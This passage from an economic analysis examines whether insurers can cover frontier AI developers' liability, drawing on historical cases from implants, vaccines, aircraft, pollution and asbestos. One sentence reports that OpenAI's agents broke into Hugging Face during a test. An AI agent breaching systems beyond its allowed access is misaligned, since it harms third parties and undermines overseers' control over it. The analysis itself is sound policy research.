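Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. *The coverage gap*, published by aicentral, reports Kalinich's view that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault that caused thousands of claims at once. An insurer that paid those claims might recover little from the developer, because OpenAI's standard contract limits what OpenAI owes a business customer to the previous 12 months' fees. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of model providers from business policies for now.

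Insurers also know less than their customers about how dangerous each customer is. Suppose half the companies seeking $10 billion of cover have a 0.2% yearly chance of a total loss and half have a 0.8% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart would have to charge each company at least $50 million a year, the average expected loss. The safer companies expect to lose only $20 million a year each, so many of them would refuse. If they all left, the insurer would have to charge the others at least $80 million. There are only a few large developers, so an insurer could investigate each one closely. But even the developers cannot fully predict their models' behaviour, so investigating them would still leave some of the risk unknown.

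A company may also take less care once it has insurance. Suppose a developer can spend $20 million a year to cut its annual chance of a $10 billion loss from 0.5% to 0.2%. The precaution reduces the expected loss by $30 million a year, so an uninsured developer that could pay the full loss would take it. A developer with full insurance at a fixed premium would save nothing by taking it, so it wouldn't. The insurer could preserve the incentive by making the developer bear more than two-thirds of the loss, or about $6.7 billion. Alternatively, it could check that the developer had taken the precaution and reduce the premium by $30 million. Insurance weakens incentives less when the harm far exceeds what a developer could pay, because the developer would have ignored much of that harm anyway.

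### The price of a $10 billion policy

An insurer has to be able to pay even a rare loss, so it must hold capital that it will seldom use. The investors who supply the capital still want a return on it every year. If costs such as salaries and commissions are left out, the premium has to cover

qL + rK

where q is the yearly chance of a total loss, L the policy limit, K the capital held against the policy and r the return that investors want from the premium. With a limit of $10 billion and a 0.5% chance of a total loss, the expected payout is $50 million a year. If the insurer holds $10 billion for this policy alone and investors want 8%, the premium must bring in another $800 million. The total is $850 million, 17 times the expected payout. If the capital could earn 4% in government bonds while it waited, the premium would only have to supply the other 4%. It would then be $450 million,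 still nine times the expected payout.

Better information about the risk would barely change this price. If the insurer learned that the chance of a loss was 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the premium would fall from $850 million to $810 million. The main obstacle to a $10 billion policy standing alone is the cost of capital. CSIS considers hidden information the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI, which may be true of ordinary business policies.

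Diversification lowers the price because the same capital can support several policies. Suppose the insurer sells ten $10 billion policies against unrelated disasters, one for an AI developer and nine for events such as earthquakes and hurricanes. Each has a 0.5% yearly chance of a total loss, and the insurer wants less than a 0.1% chance of running out of money. Capital of $10 billion would cover one disaster, but the chance of two or more in a year is 0.11%, slightly above the insurer's limit. Capital of $20 billion is more than enough, because the chance of three or more is below 0.002%. The cost of capital then falls to $160 million per policy, and the premium falls to $210 million.

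Correlation can eliminate that saving. Suppose all ten policies cover AI developers, and half of each developer's risk comes from a weakness they all share. The insurer then has a 0.25% chance each year of having to pay out on all ten policies at once, so it needs $100 billion of capital.

| Policies sold | Capital needed | Premium per policy | Premium ÷ expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $10 billion | $850 million | 17 |
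| Ten, unrelated | $20 billion | $210 million | 4.2 |
| Ten, with half the risk shared | $100 billion | $850 million | 17 |

If the shared weakness had only a 0.05% chance of causing a disaster, the insurer would meet its target by holding $20 billion. But if that disaster happened, the insurer would have $20 billion to pay $100 billion of claims, so victims could go unpaid even though every developer had bought full cover.

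AI accidents may also be less separate from insurers' other business than in the earthquake example. Insurers are competing to cover AI data centres. A serious accident could lead to claims under cyber and directors' policies as well as the developer's own cover, and could lower the value of the shares that insurers hold.

At $850 million a year, the policy would be a poor purchase for Anthropic, which has more than ten times the policy limit in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic would be paying an insurer's investors to set aside money that it already has. At $210 million, the policy might appeal to a developer with less cash, or to one whose customers insisted on proof of insurance.

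### Could insurers cover $20 billion?

Trout estimates that private insurers could cover a single company for at most about $20 billion. He starts with the largest existing policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, which have limits in the low billions. Some companies hold several policies of that size, which he thinks brings their total cover into the low tens of billions, but no higher than $20 billion.

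Insurers offer this much to long-established industries, and OpenAI's reported cover is only 1.5% of it. Airlines have decades of accident records, and planes from two airlines rarely crash on the same day for the same reason. A company's policies may also cover different things, such as its own property and its liability to others, so they might not all pay for one accident. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure, so a developer with $20 billion of cover could collect nothing after a blackout like the one described earlier.

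Trout also cites the surplus of American property and casualty insurers, the amount by which their assets exceed what they expect to owe. It was about $1.1 trillion, so $20 billion would be less than 2% of it. But that surplus also supports every other policy those insurers have sold, and estimates of those policies' combined limits are rough. Trout doubts that they exceed about ten times the surplus, but a calculation in his own footnote gives $30 trillion to $45 trillion, or 27 to 41 times.

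Insurers can pay more than $20 billion after a single event. Hurricane Katrina cost private insurers about $40 billion in 2005. But more than a million policyholders had paid premiums for that cover, and insurers had long records of earlier hurricanes to help them set prices. A few AI developers could not pay nearly as many premiums.

Trout and colleagues reached a similar estimate in 2026, concluding that AI losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. The two estimates have the same lead author, so the second adds little independent support. They expect towers of AI cover for businesses to reach billions of dollars by 2030, and only if insurers share data and agree on standards. If explicit AI cover on that scale is still years away, $20 billion is best read as an upper limit on what a developer might one day buy.

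### How cover disappeared in the 1980s

Insurers can withdraw even established cover quickly. US general liability premiums roughly tripled between 1984 and 1986. Some towns, day-care centres and midwives could not find an insurer, and many large companies lost their high-limit cover. In 1986 insurers added a near-total exclusion for pollution to the standard general liability policy. Prices eased within a few years, but the pollution exclusion remained.

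George Priest (1987), in *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law*, blamed the insurance crisis of the 1980s on courts, which had been expanding companies' liability since the 1960s. He argued that this widened the differences in risk among companies that insurers charged similar premiums. The safer companies left to insure themselves, which raised average claims among the rest. Premiums then rose and drove out more companies. His theory explains why many large companies turned to self-insurance. It explains the timing less well, because the law had been changing for two decades before premiums jumped, and premiums later eased although most of the new liability remained.

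Ralph Winter (1988), in *The Liability Crisis and the Dynamics of Competitive Insurance Markets*, put more weight on insurers' capital. Unexpectedly large claims reduce an insurer's net worth, and raising money from new investors costs more than keeping profits. Insurers therefore sell less cover and charge more until profits rebuild their capital. Anne Gron (1994), in *Capacity Constraints and Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance Markets*, found that insurers' profit margins tended to rise when their capacity fell, as this theory predicts.

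Winter later found the link the theory predicts between low capital and high prices over most of the postwar period, but not in the 1980s, possibly because his figures for American insurers missed a shortage of reinsurance, much of which came from abroad. But the behaviour of large companies in that decade supports the theory. In 1985 and 1986, groups of them funded two new insurers, ACE and XL, to sell the high-limit cover they could no longer buy elsewhere.

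Falling interest rates also helped raise premiums. Insurers invest premiums until claims come due, so they charge more when investments earn less. To pay a $100 claim in five years, an insurer needs about $57 now if it can earn 12% a year, but $71 if it can earn 7%. American interest rates fell by roughly that much between 1984 and 1986. This would have raised premiums by about a quarter, far less than the increase companies faced.

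No single explanation accounts for both the rise in prices and the loss of cover. Higher expected claims and lower interest rates probably raised the cost of insurance, and a shortage of capital then made the increase steeper.

AI cover could disappear for similar reasons. A $100 billion loss would be about 9% of American insurers' surplus. The industry as a whole could survive that, but the loss would be more than 300 times OpenAI's reported cover. Specialist AI insurers might run out of capital, and larger insurers might decide they had badly underestimated the risk. Most liability policies last only a year, so insurers could then stop covering every developer at the next renewal, including those whose models had caused no harm.

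## Has product liability slowed development in other industries?

Product liability has driven companies out of some markets and led them to do more research in others. Companies have tended to leave when they earned little from a product and had no affordable way to make it safer, and to invest in safer designs when customers wanted them. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and concerns injuries to people who used a product or patients who were treated with it.

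### Research spending across manufacturing

Liability makes a risky new product more expensive to sell, but it also makes a safer design more valuable. Whether liability increases or reduces research is therefore an empirical question.

In *Product liability, research and development, and innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) examined how large American manufacturers' spending on liability insurance related to their research spending as a share of sales between 1980 and 1984. Research spending rose with liability costs at low to moderate levels but fell with them at very high levels. At the average cost in the sample, liability raised research spending by 15%, so a firm that would otherwise have spent 2% of its sales on research would have spent 2.3%.

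The link was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes. This is the pattern to expect if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits, because courts had been paying more attention to defective designs.

The main weakness is that Viscusi and Moore compared different firms rather than the same firms before and after a change in the law. Inventive firms may sell newer products, which insurers consider riskier and charge more to cover. In that case, research would be raising insurance costs, not the other way round. Insurance spending is also a poor measure of exposure to a judgment far above a company's policy limits.

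### Implants and the suppliers that left

A later study avoids part of this problem because it examines a sudden change in liability. Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw-joint implants in the 1980s. Surgeons found that the implants were breaking up and that patients were losing bone, and in June 1990 Vitek filed for bankruptcy, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from selling it to Vitek.

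Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 suits against DuPont. The company won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In a survey from the early 1990s, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others required implant makers to promise to cover their losses and to prove they had enough insurance and assets to do so.

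Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because those products' failures could have discouraged research directly. They used a method called difference-in-differences, taking the change in patenting for other devices as an estimate of how implant patenting would have changed anyway. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. If each group had started with 100 patents a year and other devices had risen to 120, implants would have fallen to about 77.

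The decline began in 1990 and grew as more suppliers left. Implant patents by American companies also fell relative to those by foreign companies, which had better access to foreign suppliers. Patients' fear of implants probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because foreign makers would have lost customers too. The 36% figure could still be too high if companies moved researchers from implants to other devices, because that would reduce implant patents and increase the patents they are compared with. Galasso and Luo found little sign of that. They value the lost devices at $4.1 billion or more a year, but did not subtract the cost of injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

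Their model shows why suppliers left instead of raising prices. Suppose implant makers value a unit of material at anything from nothing to $1, spread evenly, and the material costs nothing to produce. If each sale exposes the supplier to an expected liability of l dollars, its most profitable price is

(1 + l) ÷ 2

With no liability, the supplier charges 50 cents and half the implant makers buy. At l = $0.50, it charges 75 cents and a quarter of them buy. Once l reaches $1, no buyer will pay enough to cover the risk, so the supplier leaves the market. Because l includes legal fees as well as damages, DuPont's victories in court did not reassure other suppliers.

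The suppliers' own research hardly changed. They sold the same polymers to makers of cars, textiles and electrical goods, and implants brought in about 0.005% as much revenue as those other markets. Galasso and Luo (2022), the published version of the study, also found no significant effect on polymer patents.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protected suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant. Implant makers remained liable. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years after the law, but did not rise above its earlier path to make up for the lost years, which suggests that the missing inventions were not merely delayed. The evidence for the recovery is weaker than for the decline, and Galasso and Luo offer it only as an illustration.

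### When protecting doctors reduced research

Limits on doctors' liability reduced medical device patenting. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) compared medical device patents in states with and without laws capping damages for pain and suffering in claims against health care providers, assigning patents to states by inventor address. Patenting was about 14% lower with a cap in place, according to Galasso and Luo's summary for the Cato Institute, which covers 1985 to 2005.

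Doctors who fear malpractice suits buy devices that reduce injuries. Suppose a monitor costs a clinic $10,000 a year and would prevent injuries for which the clinic expects to pay $12,000 in damages. The clinic buys the monitor. If a cap cuts the expected damages to $8,000, the monitor costs more than it saves and its manufacturer loses a sale. The fall in patents was largest in the medical fields where doctors were most likely to face a claim, which is consistent with this explanation.

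A cap in one state should barely change the sales of a manufacturer that sells devices across the country, so the explanation works only if inventors respond strongly to doctors nearby. States that adopted caps may also have differed from the others in ways that affected research. The caps did not seem to affect the number of patents of the highest or lowest quality, so the loss of important inventions may have been smaller than 14%.

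Protecting suppliers from liability raised research on implants because implant makers could again buy a material they needed. The suppliers had little influence on an implant's safety, so the threat of lawsuits had led many of them to refuse to sell and had produced few safer implants. Doctors, by contrast, could respond to liability by choosing safer equipment, so protecting them removed a reason to buy it. Whether a liability shield helps or harms innovation therefore depends largely on whether the protected party could have made the product safer or bought a safer one.

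Lawsuits can also reduce the number of new products without slowing research. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed leading medical device companies and found that they introduced fewer new products in the categories where lawsuits occurred, even if they had not been sued themselves. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the companies' patenting did not slow. In the 1990s, by contrast, many implant makers could not get the materials to build their products.

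### Vaccines

In February 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu. President Gerald Ford proposed vaccinating the whole US population, but the manufacturers' insurers refused to cover claims over the vaccine. Some 200 million people were due to receive the same product within months. Many would fall ill afterwards by coincidence, and insurers feared the cost of fighting even baseless suits. A real defect would have produced claims nationwide at once.

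The manufacturers would not supply the vaccine without protection. In August Congress made the federal government the defendant in their place, though it could recover money from negligent manufacturers. Vaccination began in October. The government stopped it in December after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and the government eventually paid claimants close to $100 million. That was roughly $2 for each person vaccinated, which insurers could have built into their premiums if they had known it in advance.

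The manufacturers returned soon after the law passed, which is good evidence that liability had kept them away. But they also had a strong bargaining position, because the government had already promised the public a vaccine. They might have accepted less protection if Congress had refused to take on the claims.

Manufacturers of childhood vaccines faced a surge of lawsuits in the early 1980s. Many parents blamed the whooping cough vaccine for brain damage, a link that later research mostly failed to confirm. In 1984 two of the three companies supplying the American market with the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough stopped selling it, at least for a time. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a compensation scheme, funded by a tax on each vaccine, that does not require families to prove fault. It pays less on average than the courts did, and families must apply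 to it before they can sue a manufacturer.

In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), Finkelstein measured how policy changes affected the development of new vaccines. She grouped the 1986 scheme with two policies that enlarged the vaccine market, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B and a 1993 decision that Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, would cover flu vaccination. She compared the six affected diseases or groups of diseases with 26 unaffected ones from 1983 to 1999. Before the policies, each affected disease averaged about 0.5 new clinical trials a year. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 a year, which Finkelstein describes as a 2.5-fold increase.

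Only the 1986 scheme concerned liability, so her main estimate does not isolate that scheme's effect. As a rougher check, the table averages her yearly counts before and after the scheme, which she dates from 1987.

| Disease | New trials a year, 1983–86 | New trials a year, 1987–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough | 0.50 | 2.85 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | 0.25 | 2.08 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 0.25 | 0.23 |
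| Polio | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average of the 26 unaffected diseases | 0.09 | 0.35 |

On average, trials for the four protected groups rose by about 0.8 a year more than trials for the unaffected diseases. But whooping cough and diphtheria–tetanus account for all of that difference. Manufacturers often combine those vaccines, and Finkelstein usually counted a trial of a combined vaccine once for each disease, so some trials appear in both rows. Japan had also introduced a whooping cough vaccine with milder side effects in 1981, which gave American companies a design to develop regardless of the law. Lawsuits over the old vaccine may themselves have made a gentler one more attractive.

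Finkelstein found no clear effect on patents or animal testing. Companies seem, at least at first, to have started human trials of vaccines they had already developed. She thought most of the research prompted by the 1986 scheme was probably wasteful, because three of the four protected groups already had very good vaccines. The scheme's larger benefit may have been to keep existing vaccines on sale, but she could not estimate how many children would otherwise have gone without them.

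### Light aircraft

American makers of small aircraft sold about 18,000 planes in 1978 and 928 in 1994, a fall they blamed on lawsuits. Small planes can fly for decades, and a manufacturer could face a claim over any plane it had ever built. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the industry's liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and they attribute a 90% fall in sales to this increase. Recession, high interest rates and a large stock of used planes probably contributed too.

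Nelson and Drews also found that, with fewer new planes, owners kept flying old ones, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy home-built planes, which crash more often. If Nelson and Drews are right, liability made flying more dangerous by delaying the replacement of old planes.

In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most suits against the makers of small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna and Beech returned to the market, and Piper, which had gone bankrupt, reorganised and resumed production. Output rose substantially but stayed below 1970s levels, and prices continued to rise, according to the reference article *General Aviation Revitalization Act*.

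One would expect only a partial recovery, because the Act left manufacturers liable for the first 18 years of each plane's life. If a new plane exposed its maker to $1,000 of expected liability a year for 40 years, that liability would have a present value of about $17,200 on the day of sale, at 5% interest. The Act removes only the liability for the last 22 years, which accounts for about $5,500, or roughly a third of the total.

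*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the 18-year limit to study accidents. It compared planes older and younger than 18 years, before and after 1994, and allowed for each plane's age and model. The chance of an accident fell by 13.6% for planes whose owners could no longer sue the manufacturer, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post by Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution. The likely reason is that owners or pilots became more careful, because planes of the same model have the same basic design and a manufacturer can do little to change a plane it sold 18 years ago.

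An earlier draft, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), gave a figure of about 11%, based on a sample of 20,000 planes between 1982 and 2003. It contains several checks:

- Planes that turned 18 after the law had passed showed almost the same fall.
- When the authors pretended that the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared.
- A comparison limited to planes aged 17 and 19 gave a fall of about 15%, but chance could explain a difference of that size.

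Owners also retired more old planes, flew much less at night and had their planes inspected more often. The authors estimated that the law prevented about 150 accidents and 58 deaths a year. The estimate of deaths is doubtful because it assumes that serious accidents fell as much as minor ones, but when the authors separated the two, only minor accidents had declined.

This result is narrow. Pilots can reduce their own risk and already had good reason to avoid a crash, so losing the right to sue made them somewhat more careful. The study does not test whether manufacturers would design less safe planes if they had no liability at all. Pilots' associations lobbied for the Act even though it took away their members' right to sue, presumably because they valued a supply of new planes more than that right.

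### Which conditions hold for AI developers

The table sets out the conditions that seem to have mattered most in these industries.

| Condition | Example | Response | Does it hold for frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller earns little from the risky use | Polymers for implants | Withdrawal | For some specialised uses |
| Insurers refuse cover for claims nobody can predict | Swine flu vaccine | Refusal to supply without state protection | Yes, for the largest risks |
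| A buyer who may have to pay can choose a safer product | Devices for doctors | Safer design | For some business customers |
| The same research serves many markets | Polymers | No measurable effect on research | Yes |
| The maker cannot change the product after sale | Old aircraft | More care by owners | Only for models that users can download |

Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could repeat the implant makers' experience. They expect large suppliers of general-purpose inputs to withdraw when risks are hard to predict and many of their customers are small firms that would go bankrupt if sued. A frontier developer that sells its model to start-ups fits this description. Suppose it earns $50 million a year from companies that build therapy apps, but those sales expose it to a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion judgment. The expected cost is $100 million a year, so the developer would do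 better to stop selling to them. The apps might be safer than the alternatives their users would turn to, as new planes were safer than old ones.

However, withdrawal is harder for an AI developer than it was for DuPont. DuPont could refuse an order from an implant maker, but some people who open a general chatbot to plan a holiday also discuss suicide with it. A developer would have to give up the whole service to avoid that liability entirely. If the service earns tens of billions of dollars a year, the same $100 million of expected liability justifies adding safeguards but not withdrawing the service.

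The aircraft makers abandoned a main product line, but they did so when liability costs were rising and sales were collapsing. Frontier developers' sales have grown quickly, and the developers have kept releasing models although insurers will cover only a small part of their risk. If growth stopped, the same liability would be harder for them to bear. Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues that liability does the most harm to products with new and uncertain risks, even when those products would reduce accidents. The implant makers' experience supports this, but Anthropic's so far does not, probably because its investors expect profits that no maker of jaw implants could have offered.

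Liability is most likely to lead to safer design where customers share it. A hospital that may have to pay for a model's mistakes has the same reason to choose a reliable model as a doctor has to buy a better monitor. Developers' standard contracts strengthen this effect by capping the developers' liability, but people harmed by someone else's use of a model cannot choose that model. Unlike an aircraft maker, a developer that runs its model on its own computers can correct a fault after release, so liability for old models can still lead to improvements.

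Liability from particular uses will probably affect which AI products developers sell before it affects how capable their models become. Research on a general-purpose model serves every customer, as polymer research did, so a developer that loses one market still has most of its reason to fund the research. That is a drawback if the model itself is dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so withdrawing a product would not have prevented the break-in. A developer can avoid that kind of liability only by containing its experiments better or not running them.

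## When firms could not pay, who bore the loss?

When a company could not pay for the harm it caused, victims usually collected part of what it owed them, and taxpayers or customers often paid much of the rest. It is harder to establish whether companies plan for this, because an oil driller with few assets, for example, may be trying to escape liability or may simply be a small business. The most useful studies therefore compare companies' behavior before and after a change in how much of a loss the law let them leave to others.

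### Small firms in hazardous industries

Some work makes people ill only decades later. If a large manufacturer does such work itself, sick workers can claim against everything it owns. If it hires a small independent company instead, its workers may be able to claim only against that company, whose owners can take out the profits and close it before anyone falls ill.

Suppose a process will eventually cause $100 million of disease. A manufacturer with $1 billion would have to pay for all of it. A contractor with $2 million could pay only 2%, so it can charge less for the work even without being better at it.

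Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs that companies were handing off dangerous work to protect their assets by studying the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They linked a change in liability rules in the early 1970s to a substantial shift in how many small corporations entered risky sectors, and concluded that the practice might be a significant problem.

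The inference is indirect, because a count of new firms does not show that large companies handed work to them or that any victim went unpaid. The number of small firms may also have grown for other reasons. For example, federal workplace safety rules began in the same years, and small firms may have found them easier to escape.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later study of pollution, drew on differences in when states made polluters strictly liable. It found that strict liability made toxic releases rarer and less severe, after accounting for the possibility that pollution had influenced which states adopted it. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but their number had not necessarily grown. Dangerous work can therefore move to firms that cannot pay for accidents, even if few new firms are formed.

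### Subsidiaries after the *Bestfoods* ruling

Large companies can get similar protection by keeping a dangerous plant in a subsidiary. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the owners and operators of a polluted site must pay to clean it up. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company counted as an operator. In some regions, a parent counted if it controlled its subsidiary or could have done so. The Supreme Court rejected those broad tests in *Bestfoods* in 1998, which gave parents in those regions the protection that parents elsewhere already had.

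Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to test whether protected parents let their subsidiaries pollute more. The working paper, Akey and Appel (2020), covers 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. It mainly compares plants with the same parent in different regions, and it adjusts for nationwide changes in the use of each chemical.

| Outcome | Change in the affected regions after the ruling |
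|---|---|
| Toxic releases to the ground | Up 5% to 9%, on a logarithmic scale |
| Changes to production processes that cut pollution | Down 15% to 17% |
| Subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score | Up about 1 percentage point, from an average of 4.3% |
| Production and employment | No clear change |
| Subsidiaries going out of business | No clear change |
| Releases from plants without a parent company | No clear change |

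These results fit the standard model of a company that cannot lose more than it owns. Plants seem to have spent less on preventing pollution while producing about as much as before. The changes were concentrated in subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, whose parents had the most reason to expect that they might face a claim, and were larger where the parent was close to financial distress. Releases did not rise at plants without a parent, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, so a regional boom or a change in local attitudes is a less likely explanation.

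The estimate for pollution is much less reliable than it looks. Nearly 85% of the records show no release to the ground. Because zero has no logarithm, Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. On this scale, a plant that goes from 0 to 10 pounds counts for about 25 times as much as one that goes from 100,000 to 110,000 pounds, although the second plant adds 1,000 times as much pollution. The 5% to 9% rise is also relative to the average logarithm, not to the average number of pounds.

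Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, reran one of the simpler comparisons on the same data using Poisson regression, which estimates the change in average pounds of pollution and can include zeros. They found a fall of about 5%, but the margin of error runs from a 27% fall to a 25% rise, so the data do not show whether total pollution rose, fell or stayed the same.

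The finding on pollution prevention does not depend on logarithms, because the outcome is simply whether a plant took a preventive step. But before the ruling, plants in the affected regions had been taking more of these steps than plants elsewhere. Parent companies' liability may have encouraged the extra steps, or those plants may have been making a burst of improvements that would have ended even without the ruling.

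Other evidence on subsidiaries is weaker. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer in a corporate group was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. Groups may add layers to escape liability, but more polluting businesses may also need more complicated structures.

### Texas oil and gas producers

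An oil well that has stopped producing can leak into groundwater until somebody plugs it. If its owner has disappeared or gone bankrupt, the well is called orphaned, and the state usually pays to plug it. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring producers to buy cover for environmental damage beyond what they could pay themselves. Insurers charged more to producers with weak finances or poor safety records.

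In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) compared small and large producers before and after the new rule. If small producers had been relying on bankruptcy, the rule should have affected them most. Violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small producers and hardly changed among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). A general improvement in drilling technology would probably have reduced violations in both groups.

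Only part of the improvement came from greater care. Many small producers cut their output, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Suppose 20 of 100 small firms commit ten violations a year each and the other 80 commit one each, for a total of 280. If the worst 20 leave, violations fall to 80 and the average per firm falls from 2.8 to 1, though no firm has become more careful. The published summaries report that practices also improved, but they do not separate the effect of better practices from that of exits and lower output.

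The departures still benefited the public. Boomhower found that most of the small firms' lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and its cost to society may have exceeded its value. An industry with few producers would gain less from the same rule, because a careful rival might not be ready to take over the work.

Despite the law, companies have left Texas with wells to plug. In April 2026 the state had more than 12,000 orphaned wells, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026). Larger companies sell ageing wells to smaller ones, which sometimes fail before plugging them. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* puts the usual cost of plugging and cleaning up a well at $20,000 to $40,000, so 12,000 wells would cost $240 million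 to $480 million.

The cover that producers must provide is often too small. Suppose a company with 50 wells has posted a bond of $50,000, and plugging each well costs $30,000. Plugging them all would cost $1.5 million, and the bond would cover about 3% of that. The owners would lose less by forfeiting the bond than by plugging the wells. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes a company called Remnant, which collected several hundred old wells from 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years. Campaigners call this route "the playbook". *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (Peltz, 2026) reports that Utah and New Mexico have since raised the sums that producers must set aside.

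Even when regulators identify the polluter, the public may have to pay. The city of Midland, Texas, complained to the state in 2007 that a disposal well belonging to a small company, Heritage Standard, had contaminated its groundwater. Regulators ordered the company to clean up the contamination, but Heritage Standard filed for bankruptcy in 2010. The company also abandoned six wells that the state now has to deal with, according to Inside Climate News.

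### Underground fuel tanks

Petrol stations store fuel in buried tanks that can leak for years before anyone notices. Federal rules issued in 1988 required most owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, or to join a state fund offering similar protection (Cato Institute, *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*). The EPA (2014), the federal environmental regulator, says the cover must pay for clean-up and injuries to others.

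Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that two older approaches to preventing tank leaks had failed. Fines after a leak did little to deter small firms that could declare bankruptcy. Firms also ignored orders to manage their tanks properly, because regulators could not afford to inspect everyone. An insurer has its own money at stake and can charge more for a tank that is likely to leak.

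R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation* describes a comparison of Michigan, which made private insurance compulsory, with Indiana and Illinois, which kept their state programmes. A companion study, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* by Yin, Kunreuther and White, estimates that replacing a state fund with private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20%. In one state this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved over $400 million, or roughly $130,000 a leak.

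Owners responded by closing or replacing leak-prone tanks. Closing a tank is a reduction in activity rather than an increase in care, but both responses reduced leaks at stations that could stay in business. The departure of the worst drillers from Texas is weaker evidence that liability made firms take more care.

A state fund could already pay for clean-up before the change, so the comparison was not between insured and uninsured owners. The difference was that owners of old tanks now had to pay more for cover than owners of new ones. Guaranteeing that money will be available protects victims, but it reduces accidents only if the price of cover reflects the risk. Part of the recorded fall could also be due to less reporting, because an owner whose premium might rise has less reason to report a small leak than one whose state will pay to clean it up.

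Private insurance worked here partly because tank leaks were common and fairly cheap. Insurers could base their prices on thousands of past leaks, and $1 million would cover most new ones.

### Johns-Manville and asbestos

Johns-Manville was the largest American producer of asbestos, a mineral fibre used in insulation. Breathing the fibres can cause lung disease and cancer, often 20 to 50 years later. Company officials knew of serious dangers decades before most workers did. Few workers could sue successfully until 1973, when a federal appeals court upheld manufacturers' strict liability for failing to warn them.

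By August 1982 the company faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected tens of thousands more. It estimated the eventual cost at $2 billion, nearly twice its net worth of $1.1 billion. Its insurers were disputing which policies applied, because a worker might have inhaled fibres in 1950 and fallen ill in 1980. The company was still paying its bills when it filed for bankruptcy.

The filing stopped the lawsuits, and most claimants then waited more than six years for payment. Under the reorganisation plan, the business continued and a new trust took over all asbestos claims, including those of people who had not yet fallen ill. The trust received insurance money, long-term debt owed by the company, half the company's shares and a right to part of its future profits. In return, nobody could sue the reorganised company over its old asbestos products.

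The trust opened in 1988 and at first paid claims at their full agreed value. It had expected no more than about 100,000 claims over its lifetime, but about 150,000 had arrived by 1990 and it was running out of cash. A court suspended most payments. When they resumed in 1995, the trust paid 10% of each claim's value. It cut the share to 5% in 2001 and has since paid between about 5% and 7.5%. A later claimant could therefore receive as little as $5,000 on a claim that would have paid an early claimant $100,000.

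A victim who received a 5% payment may have recovered more of the loss from other companies, because many workers had handled products from several companies and could claim against all of them. But many of the other manufacturers went bankrupt too. By 2011 there were about 60 asbestos trusts, and the typical large one was paying about 25% of a claim's value. Health insurers and public programmes bore some of the remaining loss.

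Keeping Johns-Manville in business helped its victims. The trust that compensated them eventually owned more than three-quarters of the shares, so it received most of the money when Berkshire Hathaway bought the company for about $1.9 billion in 2001. The old shareholders had lost nearly all of their investment.

The company probably did not plan this outcome when it exposed workers to asbestos, since it could hardly have foreseen how far liability would expand. But it chose bankruptcy deliberately, and other companies copied it. In 1994 Congress added rules for asbestos trusts to the bankruptcy code, including protection for some parent companies and insurers that contribute money.

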